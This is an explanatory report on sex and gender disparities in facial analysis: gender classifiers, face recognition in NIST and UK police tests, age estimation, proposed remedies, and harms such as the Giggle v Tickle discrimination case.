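| Classifier | Neutral women / men, version 2.1 | Unhappy women, version 2.1 | Neutral women / men, version 3.5 | Unhappy women, version 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 80.9 / 87.5 | 28.5 | 83.0 / 89.8 | 12.3 |
| DeepFace | 51.1 / 99.6 | 11.3 | 76.5 / 100.0 | 9.7 |
| FairFace | 96.8 / 98.9 | 91.3 | 99.8 / 100.0 | at least 88.7 |

DeepFace labelled about nine in ten "unhappy" women as male. For "happy" women from version 2.1, DeepFace was correct 68.7 per cent of the time and InsightFace 84.8 per cent. The word "unintelligent" had nearly as strong an effect as "unhappy". DeepFace was correct for 64.0 per cent of "intelligent" women and 18.5 per cent of "unintelligent" women. For men, it was correct at least 98.5 per cent of the time with every adjective.

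Attractiveness also affected accuracy. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of version 2.1 alone, found that InsightFace correctly classified 94.6 per cent of "attractive" women and 73.0 per cent of "unattractive" ones. With version 3.5, InsightFace correctly classified 49.2 per cent of "unattractive" women.

Black women were usually misclassified most often. On neutral faces from version 3.5, InsightFace and DeepFace each classified 58.5 per cent of Black women correctly, and InsightFace classified only 1 per cent of unhappy Black women as women. The breakdown for version 2.1 is less reliable. It lists InsightFace as correct for 39.5 per cent of neutral Black women, but the average across the three equally large groups is 80.9 per cent, which would require the other two to average more than 100 per cent.

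These numbers don't measure error rates for real women. The correct label for each face came from the word in the prompt, and nobody checked whether people would see the face as a woman's. The adjectives also changed several things at once. In version 3.5, the "unhappy" women looked sad, older and less groomed, and wore no make-up. The 2025 study lists age, expression and missing make-up as possible reasons for the errors but leaves separating their effects to later work. Results also depend on the generator. DeepFace's accuracy on neutral women rose by 25 points from one generator version to the other.

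But bad pictures are only part of the explanation. The FairFace classifier recognized 91.3 per cent of the unhappy women from version 2.1 as women, and it was almost always right about men, so it was not simply calling everybody female. Most of those women's faces must therefore have contained enough information for a correct label, but DeepFace and InsightFace failed to use it.

### Tests on real faces in 2025 and 2026

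Companies and researchers can now also ask a general-purpose AI model for a person's gender. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this with a prompt that requires a one-word answer, "male" or "female", and counts anything else as wrong. A refusal to guess therefore scores the same as a wrong guess.

Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four general models on images from Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of real participants. None of them refused. With 120 samples from each gender, the percentages of correct labels were:

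| Model | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 94.2 | 99.2 | 5.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | 93.3 | 97.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni (Alibaba) | 94.2 | 97.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3n (Google) | 99.2 | 98.3 | −0.8 |

Gemini's gap comes from seven mislabelled women and one mislabelled man. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 15, so the ranking of the four models means little. On a second collection, Phi-4 was correct 48.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while the other three were correct more than 94 per cent of the time. All four models date from 2025, so they may not represent the best models of late 2026.

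Gemini is a commercial product but not a face-analysis service like those audited in 2018. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give women's and men's error rates for the current version of such a service. The closest is *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025), which went online in 2025 but comes from a 2023 workshop. It tested Amazon Rekognition and Clarifai on 400 photographs, half showing people with Down syndrome.

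Among people without Down syndrome, Amazon's service was correct for 99 per cent of women and 94 per cent of men, and Clarifai's for 98 and 97 per cent. This is weak evidence that the gap had closed or reversed, because each group had only 100 photographs, hand-picked for quality. Both services labelled 15 per cent of men and boys with Down syndrome as female, and all of those errors were on children or adolescents.

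On clear photographs of real people, recent models' error rates for women and men seem to differ by about five percentage points or less, and the rate for women is sometimes lower. Some free classifiers that developers still use do far worse on certain women. It is not known how well Amazon's current service performs on darker-skinned or older women.

### Three remedies and who gained from them

Three studies from late 2025 tried to narrow the gap by changing how a classifier learns. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* built a more balanced training dataset, Dong and colleagues balanced the labels a classifier produces for itself, and Krishnan added written captions to the training photographs. The table shows the percentage of correct labels before and after each change for selected groups. For the rebalanced dataset, "before" refers to a classifier of the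 same design trained on FairFace.

| Remedy | Faces in the test | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalanced collection | Black | 65.0 → 72.1 | 75.8 → 73.5 |
| Rebalanced collection | East Asian | 84.5 → 81.0 | 68.2 → 74.1 |
| Balanced self-labelling | Mostly East Asian | 48.6 → 77.3 | 97.9 → 82.4 |
| Captions | Black | 64.2 → 77.0 | 89.5 → 85.0 |
| Captions | White | 82.7 → 89.5 | 89.8 → 90.8 |

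The rebalanced collection, BalancedFace, combines FairFace with a second public collection, UTKFace, and fills the remaining gaps, such as infants and people over 70, from other sources. It is designed to represent each of 189 combinations of age, race and gender equally.

It improved results for Black and Indian women but lowered them by 0.7 to 3.5 points for white, East Asian and Southeast Asian women. The gap between the best and worst groups of women narrowed from 19.5 to 8.9 points, with about a third of the change coming from the decline for East Asian women, the best group. Results for women in their sixties improved from 57.9 to 63.2 per cent, but a classifier trained on UTKFace alone had reached 68.0. The researchers seem to have tested each classifier on photographs held back from its own collection, so some of the differences may come from how easy or hard the test photographs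 were.

BalancedFace balances age, race and gender, but not hair or make-up. Earlier results from Balakrishnan and colleagues suggested a different fix, which was to add more training pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

Dong and colleagues' method, pseudo-balancing, is for developers who have many photographs but no labels. The existing classifier labels the new photographs, and the developer keeps only the high-confidence labels. The developer then draws equal numbers of "female" and "male" faces from this set, trains the classifier on them, and repeats the process. Without the equal draw, a classifier that misclassifies half of all women as male would keep training on its own wrong labels. In the test, accuracy on women was only 54.1 per cent without the equal draw, compared with 77.3 per cent with it.

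Part of this gain came with more errors on men. In a test with 1,252 people of each gender, about 360 fewer women and 195 more men got the wrong label. A variant with adjustable confidence limits did equally well on women (77.1 per cent) and much better on men (89.6 per cent). Dong and colleagues still present the first version as fairer because its gap is 5 points instead of 12.5. Its gap is smaller only because it misclassifies more men, and the possibility of such a result is an old objection to equalizing error rates. They also don't report how much of the gap they could have closed just by moving the original classifier's threshold.

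When the new photographs showed only East Asian women, the equal draw reduced accuracy on women from 74.6 to 44.1 per cent. Every "male" label was wrong, so half of the training labels were false. The method needs no labels of its own, but it does need photographs that somebody has already tried to balance between women and men.

Krishnan's captions come from a program that describes pictures in words. During training, the classifier learns from each photograph and its caption, while a small additional network learns to predict the caption's contribution from the photograph alone, so the classifier needs only the photograph when in use. The captions are meant to help the classifier learn features that it would not learn from the gender label alone.

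This remedy mostly reduced errors on women. On FairFace photographs, accuracy for women rose in six of the seven racial groups, by 2 to 13 points, while accuracy for men changed by less than 2 points in most groups. Accuracy fell most for Black men. The "before" figures for Indian and Latino people are identical to three decimals, which looks like a copying error, so the changes for those two groups are doubtful. On UTKFace photographs, accuracy rose most for Asian men, from 68.8 to 84.1 per cent, but fell for Asian women, from 93.5 to 89.2 per cent.

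CLIP, an existing technique that also learns from pictures and captions, was more accurate for Black women than Krishnan's method. It was correct for 80.1 per cent of Black women and 80.4 per cent of Black men. That left almost no gender gap among Black people, but CLIP mislabelled nearly twice as many Black men as the classifier trained on photographs alone.

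## Gender gaps in face recognition and age estimation

Critics of police face recognition often cite the error rates of gender classifiers. Matt Wood of AWS objected in 2019 that a test of face analysis doesn't show how accurate face recognition is. Academic researchers have made the same complaint about the press. Gbekevi, Vela Achu and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy*, cite the New York Times headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", which was based on an audit that had tested only gender classifiers.

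Wood is right that the audits measured gender classification, not face recognition. A gender classifier labels a single face, while recognition software scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A company's gender classifier could therefore perform badly even if its recognition software performs well.

But this doesn't settle whether the two kinds of error are correlated. The same company often builds both gender classifiers and face matchers, perhaps with similar training photographs. Photographs that a gender classifier mislabels might also cause more matching errors. Or a group with a high error rate in one task might have a high rate in the other, even if the errors fall on different members of the group. So far the evidence is mostly against the first possibility and partly supports the second.

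### Matching the faces that gender classifiers got wrong

Gbekevi and colleagues tested the first possibility with the same mugshot-style images and three gender classifiers that Qiu and colleagues used in 2021. They compared the faces with two recognition programs, one open-source and one commercial. They set each program's threshold so that it wrongly matched 1 in 10,000 image pairs showing two different white men, and applied it to everyone.

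Among both African American and white women, pairs with one image mislabelled by the gender classifier produced fewer false matches than average, with all three classifiers and both recognition programs. When both images were mislabelled, false matches were usually slightly more common than average. Among African American men, the false match rate rose from about 0.04 per cent for all pairs to 0.05 per cent with one mislabelled image and at most 0.54 per cent with two. Pairs with two mislabelled images were rare. With Microsoft's classifier, they made up 0.14 per cent of the pairs of African American women and 0.01 per cent of the pairs of African American men. The classifiers made too few errors on white men for a useful comparison.

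A woman whom a classifier labels male probably looks unlike most other women in the collection, so the software would be less likely to confuse her with one of them, though two such women may resemble each other. Qiu and colleagues had found the same pattern in the average similarity scores.

In a second experiment, Gbekevi and colleagues took the images that Microsoft's classifier had mislabelled and searched for each person's closest lookalike among women and among men. For African American women, the highest similarity score averaged 0.799 against other women and 0.782 against men. For white women, it averaged 0.765 against other women and 0.772 against men. The slightly higher score against men may mean little, because the collection has three times as many images of white men as of white women, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

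The researchers conclude that gender classification errors do not cause recognition errors, but their evidence covers only false matches. They did not test whether the software more often fails to match two photographs of the same woman when she has been misclassified as a man.

### Women's false matches in NIST's tests

NIST has the most data on differences between whole groups. In its 2019 report on demographic effects, it found consistently more false matches among women than among men across programs and sets of photographs. This effect was smaller than the effect of race, according to the summary reproduced in Explore AI Ethics (2019). Between some countries, false match rates differed by a factor of 100.

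The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a NIST example in which the false match rate was 0.1 per cent for Black women, 0.025 per cent for Black men and, by implication, 0.01 per cent for white men. The trade association points out that all these rates are low. That is fair when the software compares two photographs, as at a passport gate, but a database search compares one photograph with thousands or millions. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a search through 1,000 photographs of other Black women would produce one false match on average.

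NIST also tested searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found higher false positive rates for African American women. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex* (Price, 2019), which reprints a NIST release, reports that some programs did not have this problem and that the most equitable programs were also among the most accurate.

NIST's current results are on its *FRTE Demographics* page, in tables last updated in March 2025. For each program, NIST compares women's and men's false match rates within 25 groups (five regions of birth by five age groups) and combines the ratios into a geometric mean, where 1 is parity. Each comparison pairs two people of the same sex, age group and region, using high-quality frontal portraits, so bad photographs can't explain a high ratio. Opposite gaps can still cancel out in the average. A program that falsely matches women four times as often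 as men in one region and a quarter as often in another averages 1 across the two.

Comparisons between extreme groups don't isolate the effect of sex. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites NIST's 2022 report, in which a threshold that gives Polish men aged 35 to 50 a false match rate of 1 in 25,000 gives Nigerian women over 65 a rate of about 1 in 35. The women's rate is about 700 times the men's, but the two groups also differ in age and country.

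The gender gap in false non-matches is harder to summarize. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a consensus that women often have higher rates of both false matches and false non-matches. NIST's current summary table breaks down false non-matches by region of birth but not by sex.

### Hair, make-up and resemblance

Anything that changes a woman's appearance between two photographs can lower the photographs' similarity score and lead to a false non-match. False matches, by contrast, are more likely between women whose faces look alike.

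Researchers use a number called d-prime to measure how well a program separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs:

d′ = (mean score of same-person pairs − mean score of different-person pairs) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. Gbekevi and colleagues summarize a 2020 study by Albiero and colleagues, who found that women's faces had a lower d-prime than men's. Women showed a wider range of expressions, and hair more often covered part of their faces. Leaving out the partly covered faces improved women's d-prime but did not bring it up to men's. Training a program on equal numbers of women and men did not close the gap either.

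*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* examined false non-matches and false matches separately. Comparing women and men with equal amounts of visible face reduced women's excess of false non-matches. When the images were also balanced for make-up, women had fewer false non-matches than men. False matches seem to have another cause. Grouping the faces by similarity suggested that the software rates two different women as more alike than two different men. NIST likewise attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity, and says they occur even in pristine photographs. It also mentions the under-representation of a group in training photographs as a possible cause, so the similarity may come partly from the software rather than the faces.

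Gender classifiers tend to mislabel women with short hair, while recognition programs make more errors when hair falls across the face. Hair affects the two tasks in opposite ways, which is a good reason not to infer one error rate from the other.

A low d-prime is also harder to fix than a shift in scores. Another study that Gbekevi and colleagues summarize found that African Americans' scores were higher than white people's for both same-person and different-person pairs. A shared threshold therefore produces more false matches and fewer false non-matches for African Americans. Some programs separated the two kinds of pair about equally well for both groups, so using a different threshold for each group could remove much of the difference. But if women's two sets of scores overlap more than men's, no threshold can bring both of women's error rates down to the men's level.

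### The UK's police database search

British police use face recognition to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They upload a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, and the software returns the most similar photographs. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software comes from Cognitec, one of the companies whose gender classifiers NIST tested in 2015.

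The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, and published the results in December 2025. For NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, then searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,914 of the searches, the collection contained no photograph of the volunteer, so any result above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the percentage of these searches that returned at least one false positive.

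| Person searched for | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 18.7 | 41.7 |
| All men | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 23.2 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
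| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the difference between women's and men's rates is statistically significant, but Black women account for almost all of it. The combined rate for Asian and white volunteers is about 1.2 per cent for women and 1.8 per cent for men. At 0.75, women have a higher rate than men in all three ethnic groups.

Black women had the highest error rates in both gender classification and face recognition, which partly supports the critics who inferred a recognition problem from the gender classifiers. The pattern by age was different. Cognitec's gender classifiers had done worse on older women, but in the NPL recognition test, volunteers aged 42 and over had a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent at a threshold of 0.8, compared with 5.2 per cent for people in their twenties.

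The press reported a larger ratio. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey write that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings (9.9 per cent against 0.1 per cent). The 0.1 per cent appears to represent a single false positive, so the ratio is very uncertain. The rate for Black women is clearly high, even with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

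There was no comparable gap in missed matches. When the collection contained the volunteer, at a threshold of 0.8 the software found the right photograph in 98.9 per cent of searches for women and 99.0 per cent of searches for men. At 0.9, it found 92.9 per cent for women and 90.8 per cent for men, a difference that chance could explain. Black men had the highest rate of missed matches at that threshold, 17 per cent.

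A threshold of 0.9 would thus have removed every false positive in this test, but would also have missed 8 per cent of the true matches. Police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 after learning of the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report that the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. Some of the lost potential matches were presumably false.

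The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell the two reporters which threshold is in use, but the Home Office says that the operational setting finds the true match in over 99 per cent of searches. In NPL's results, the system reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where women have more false positives than men.

The rates in real searches could be much higher than in the table. The police database is about 100 times as large as the test collection, and CCTV pictures are often worse than the volunteers' photographs. If the software compares the uploaded picture with each photograph, ten times as many photographs of Black women would raise their false positive rate at the 0.8 threshold from 9.9 per cent to about 65 per cent. NIST cautions that some search programs don't work this way, so only a test on a larger collection could give the real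 figure.

Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version, 5.5, and that later versions had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Idemia's program separately on the same volunteers. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between those scores produced no errors for any group.

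Outside that range, gender gaps reappeared. At a lower threshold, 9.1 per cent of searches for Black women and 3.6 per cent of those for Black men gave a false positive, though with so few volunteers that difference is not statistically significant. At a much higher threshold, the program found the right photograph in 93.6 per cent of women's searches and 96.4 per cent of men's, a significant difference. A larger database would raise the highest score for a wrong match, and blurred pictures would lower some scores for correct matches, so there may be no perfect threshold in police work.

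### Wrongful arrests

When police search a database for an unknown person's face, a false positive mainly affects the person whose custody photograph is wrongly matched. That person is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the uploaded picture, so the number of women wrongly suspected also depends on how often police search for women.

NPL estimated this effect using arrest figures, in which women make up about 15 per cent of those arrested. If uploaded pictures had the same mix, women would be 27 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.7. Women would be over-represented, but most of the people wrongly suspected would still be men. The real share of women is probably lower than 27 per cent, because half the photographs in the test collection were of women.

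A count of wrongful arrests can't show whether the software makes more errors on women without the number of searches. At least one documented wrongful arrest involved a woman. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face recognition search returned an old photograph of her. Prosecutors dropped the case the next month.

In the UK, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a false match. A trained operator and an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence, are supposed to review every search result. These checks do not always work. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence, not evidence, according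 to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors' warning about bias concerned ethnic minorities.

### Girls, boys and age checks

Age estimation, like gender classification, is a form of face analysis, and shops and websites increasingly use it to enforce age limits. The software's estimates are often several years off, so sellers usually set the threshold well above the legal age. Under a policy called Challenge 25, anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older passes, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. If the legal age is 18, a false positive is someone under 18 whom the software estimates to be 25 or older, and a false negative is an adult who has to show a document because the software estimates them to be under 25.

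Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report NIST's tests of age estimation in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* and have updated them several times. The August 2025 edition covers 33 programs. Under Challenge 25, on photographs from US immigration offices, 30 of them had a higher false positive rate for girls aged 14 to 17 than for boys of the same age. The table gives the percentage of under-18s that some of these programs would have let through with the age threshold set at 25 and at 28.

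| Program | Boys, bar at 25 | Girls, bar at 25 | Boys, bar at 28 | Girls, bar at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Regula 000 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Incode 001 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Yoti 003 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Dermalog 002 | 3.4 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Daon 000 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The girls and boys in these photographs may differ in average age, which matters because software mistakes far more 17-year-olds than 14-year-olds for adults. But the gap also appears among 17-year-olds alone. Yoti's program estimated that 12 per cent of the girls born in East Asia were 25 or older, compared with 2 per cent of the boys. For those born in East Africa, the figures were 11 and 1.2 per cent. One exception is an older Neurotechnology program, which put 76 per cent of the East African boys at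 25 or older, compared with 39 per cent of the girls.

Raising the age threshold narrows the gender gap in percentage points but inconveniences more adults. With Yoti's program, raising it from 25 to 28 cuts the share of girls wrongly passed from 5.6 to 1.4 per cent, but the share of adults who need another form of proof rises from about 9 to 15 per cent. A seller could set a higher threshold for girls only, but the software would first have to classify each customer's gender.

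Newer age-estimation programs seem to be doing better. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports falling average errors and smaller differences between groups in NIST's May 2026 results. Programs have traditionally made larger average errors on women's faces, but one that the company ROC submitted in February 2026 was off by an average of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest figure for that group so far, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

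Among adults, men can be at a disadvantage. Onfido, a program new to the test in May 2026, had a false negative rate of 6.0 per cent for women and 12.8 per cent for men. A program that tends to estimate higher ages for female faces would both let through more underage girls and stop fewer adult women.

The age limit determines which of these errors does harm. Hanaoka and colleagues also list checks that a person is young enough, such as for a teenagers' chat room, where overestimating a girl's age would keep her out.

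## How a wrong label can harm someone

A wrong gender label can do serious harm or none, depending on who receives the label and what they do with it. Similarly, when a system overestimates a girl's age, the harm to her depends on what she is trying to buy or join.

### Two kinds of harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm in a 2017 conference paper on bias in machine learning. Crawford popularized the distinction that December in a lecture, *The Trouble with Bias*. A system does allocative harm when it withholds a good or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job interview, and representational harm when it demeans people, stereotypes them or fails to recognize them, even if they lose nothing material. Crawford argued that researchers had focused on allocative harm because it is immediate and easier to measure.

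A single wrong gender label can harm someone in two ways. If software labels a woman as a man and keeps her out of an app for women, she loses the use of the app, and a company has in effect told her that she doesn't look like a woman.

Representational harm can also reach people whom the software never labelled, because anyone who reads its output sees the stereotypes it repeats. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, describes photo-captioning software that tended to call a man in a kitchen a woman. In the training photographs, cooking was 33 per cent more likely to involve women, and the software widened that disparity to 68 per cent.

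### From the vendor to the person

Two companies are usually involved before a gender label affects anyone. A vendor such as Amazon or Kairos sells the classifier. A developer then builds it into an app, a door or an advertising screen, and decides what happens to a person who gets each label.

The audits of 2017 and 2018 tested only the vendors' classifiers, so their results excluded any errors an app might add. None of the parliamentarians in the test photos lost anything when a classifier mislabelled them. The audits therefore measured errors that a developer could pass on to users, but did not measure any resulting harm.

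A developer's choices can greatly change how many people a classifier's errors affect, but the vendor's error rate alone doesn't show by how much. Suppose an app for women uses a classifier that labels 10.7 per cent of women male, as Microsoft's did in 2017, and gives every refused woman a second try. If the errors on a woman's two selfies are independent, only about 1.1 per cent of women fail both times (0.107 × 0.107). If the classifier mislabels a woman because of her short hair, her second selfie will probably fail too, and the share stays close to 10.7 per cent.

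### Giggle and Roxanne Tickle

The best-documented dispute over such a gender check concerns Giggle, an Australian social app for women that Sall Grover launched in 2020. New users had to send a selfie, which the app passed to Kairos, whose classifier had mislabelled 22.5 per cent of the darker-skinned women in the August 2018 re-test. Giggle warned on its website that the software had trouble verifying trans users (The Verge, *This girls-only app uses AI to screen a user's gender*, 2020) and advised trans girls to contact support to get round the check (Xtra Magazine, *What it means for trans folks when AI 'verifies' our genders*).

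Ritschel (2022) reported in the Independent that trans women and women of colour said the software had refused them. These complaints are the most direct evidence that a gender classifier has shut women out of something, but they don't establish how many women it refused. The 22.5 per cent error rate can't supply that number either. Kairos's chief executive at the time, Melissa Doval, said the company had changed its algorithm after the audit, according to a Business Insider article in the AI Incident Database. Giggle had also chosen an unusually lenient setting.

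That setting came to light because Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, took Giggle and Grover to court. The Federal Court of Australia set out the facts in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026). Tickle had surgery in 2019, and in 2020 Queensland reissued her birth certificate to record her sex as female. In February 2021 she sent Giggle a selfie, and the software accepted it. Grover testified that the company had set the software below its maximum reliability so that it would err towards admitting people.

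Giggle's staff could review the photographs the software had accepted, and they removed a substantial number of users this way. In September or early October 2021 somebody, probably Grover, looked at Tickle's selfie during such a review, took her for a man and restricted her account. Tickle wrote to ask what had gone wrong. Grover offered to look into it personally, then looked up the selfie, thought it showed a man and blocked Tickle's number.

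The software therefore let Tickle in, and people made both of the decisions that went against her. The software's label matched her gender identity and her birth certificate, and was wrong only by Grover's standard of sex at birth. Tickle's exclusion is a documented harm, but a classifier's error did not cause it.

The software's setting still contributed indirectly. A lenient threshold also admits more men, so Giggle needed people to check the admissions. They judged faces by appearance, as the software did, but more strictly. They excluded a woman whom the software had accepted, although human review is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes, as it is in police searches.

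### What the Australian courts decided

In August 2024 the trial judge found that Giggle had indirectly discriminated against Tickle and awarded her 10,000 Australian dollars. Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. The judge found that Giggle had imposed a condition of looking like a cisgender woman. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination mainly because the evidence did not establish that Grover knew Tickle was trans.

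On 15 May 2026, three appeal judges disagreed with the earlier ruling. Australian law defines gender identity to include a person's gender-related appearance, and the judges held that someone can discriminate on the basis of gender identity without knowing how the other person identifies. Giggle had a policy of excluding trans women, and Grover had applied it by judging Tickle's face. The judges compared Tickle with a cisgender woman seeking to join, who would have been admitted, and found that excluding Tickle and refusing to readmit her were both direct discrimination. They doubled the award to 20,000 dollars, including 8,000 for aggravating conduct.

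Giggle had also relied on a provision that protects special measures for achieving equality between women and men. The appeal judges held that such a measure gives no protection against a claim of gender identity discrimination. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) reports that the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused on 10 September 2026 to hear a further appeal by Giggle, finding "no reason to doubt" how the appeal judges had read that provision. The blog opposes the ruling and points out that such a refusal sets no precedent, though the appeal judgment still binds single judges of the Federal Court.

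The reasoning seems to apply to automated checks as well. If Grover did not need to know that Tickle was trans, a company with the same policy could hardly defend itself by arguing that its software has no information about users' identities. But the judges did not consider the case of a cisgender woman whom software rejects by mistake under a policy meant to admit her. Nobody in the case argued that one of the law's general exemptions applied, such as the one for services that can only be provided to one sex.

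### Searching the wrong half of a database

NIST's proposal to use gender classification to speed up database searches would bring the classifier's errors into face recognition. Suppose the police have a picture of an unknown woman, and her custody photograph is in their database under "female". If a classifier labels the new picture "male", the software compares it only with photographs of men and can't find her, however good it is at matching faces.

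The chance of finding a woman who is in the database is

(1 − false male rate) × share of matches the recognition software finds

In the National Physical Laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.8, the British police software found 98.9 per cent of the women and 99.0 per cent of the men who were in the collection. If police first split the search by gender using a classifier with Microsoft's 2017 error rates, they would find 88.3 per cent of the women and 96.4 per cent of the men, and the gap would grow from 0.1 to about 8 percentage points.

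The loss could be larger if the agency also used the classifier to sort the photographs already in the database. The software would then compare a person's two pictures only if both had the same label. If errors were independent, this would happen for 80.9 per cent of women (0.893² + 0.107²) and 94.9 per cent of men. In practice, the classifier is probably more likely to mislabel a woman it has already mislabelled once. Her two pictures would then get the same label more often, so the loss would be smaller than these figures imply.

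Ngan and Grother suggested narrowing the search only when a face has a clear score, which would reduce the problem but not solve it. At the 3.5 per cent error rate that IBM reported for its most confident labels, about one in 29 darker-skinned women with such a label would still be searched for only among men.

Searching the wrong half can also produce a false lead. In Gbekevi and colleagues' lookalike searches, African American women's male lookalikes scored almost as high as their female ones. A system that always returns the most similar photographs would therefore give the police a list of men. An officer who could see that the person in the picture was a woman would presumably discard the list, but a blurred picture might leave the officer unsure.

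All of this harm is inferred. NIST described a possible use, and nobody seems to have documented an investigation that failed in this way. The mislabelled person isn't always the one harmed. A wanted woman benefits if the police search for her among men, and her victims are harmed. The same mistake would harm a missing woman whom the police were trying to identify.

### Advertisements and miscounted crowds

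A woman loses very little if a screen mislabels her as a man and shows her an advertisement for men's razors. When the advertisement offers something valuable, however, correct labels can do more harm than wrong ones. For example, a screen at a railway station might advertise engineering jobs only to people it labels male. With a false male rate of 10.7 per cent, about one woman in ten would see the advertisement, while a perfect classifier would hide it from every woman. The injustice comes from choosing the audience by gender, and reducing the error rate for women would make it worse.

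Audience counts go wrong in the same way as researchers' counts of women in search results. If half of a crowd are women and the classifier has Microsoft's 2017 error rates, it labels 0.5 × 89.3 per cent + 0.5 × 2.6 per cent = 46 per cent of the crowd female. With q for the share labelled female, m for the false male rate and f for the false female rate, the true share of women is

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f) = (0.4595 − 0.026) / (1 − 0.107 − 0.026) = 0.50

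A classifier with a higher error rate on women than on men can still overcount women. The two kinds of error cancel out when women's share of the crowd equals the error rate on men divided by the sum of the two error rates, which is 19.5 per cent at these rates. When the share is smaller, more men are labelled female than women are labelled male. If women make up 10 per cent of the crowd, for example, the classifier reports 11.3 per cent.

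The correction also fails if the crowd differs from the people in the test. The table shows results for two crowds, each half women, calculated from Microsoft's 2017 error rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. All figures are percentages.

| Crowd | Women labelled male | Men labelled female | Counted as women | After correction with the overall error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned | 20.8 | 6.0 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
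| Lighter-skinned | 1.7 | 0.0 | 49.2 | 53.7 |

A chain with a shop in each neighbourhood would wrongly conclude that the first shop attracts fewer women. Correcting both counts with the overall error rates (10.7 and 2.6 per cent) increases the false difference between the shops from 6.6 to 7.6 points. The chain would need separate error rates for each crowd.

If the retailer then stocked fewer products for women in the first shop, every woman who shopped there would have less choice, including those the classifier had labelled correctly. This harm is also inferred. The arithmetic is certain, but there is no documented case of a shop changing its stock because of such an error.

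### Counting women in generated pictures

Researchers also use classifiers to count the women in AI-generated pictures. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) asked four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of people in 20 occupations, with prompts that did not mention gender, such as "a photo of a {occupation}". They then had DeepFace label the 8,000 results. DeepFace labelled 76.4 per cent of the people male. Even in ten occupations that mostly employ women, such as nurse and librarian, it labelled 57.6 per cent male.

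DeepFace is a risky choice for this. It was correct for only 51.1 per cent of women but 99.6 per cent of men on Doh and colleagues' neutral faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the same four versions. At those rates, it would label 74 per cent of people male in a set of pictures split equally between women and men.

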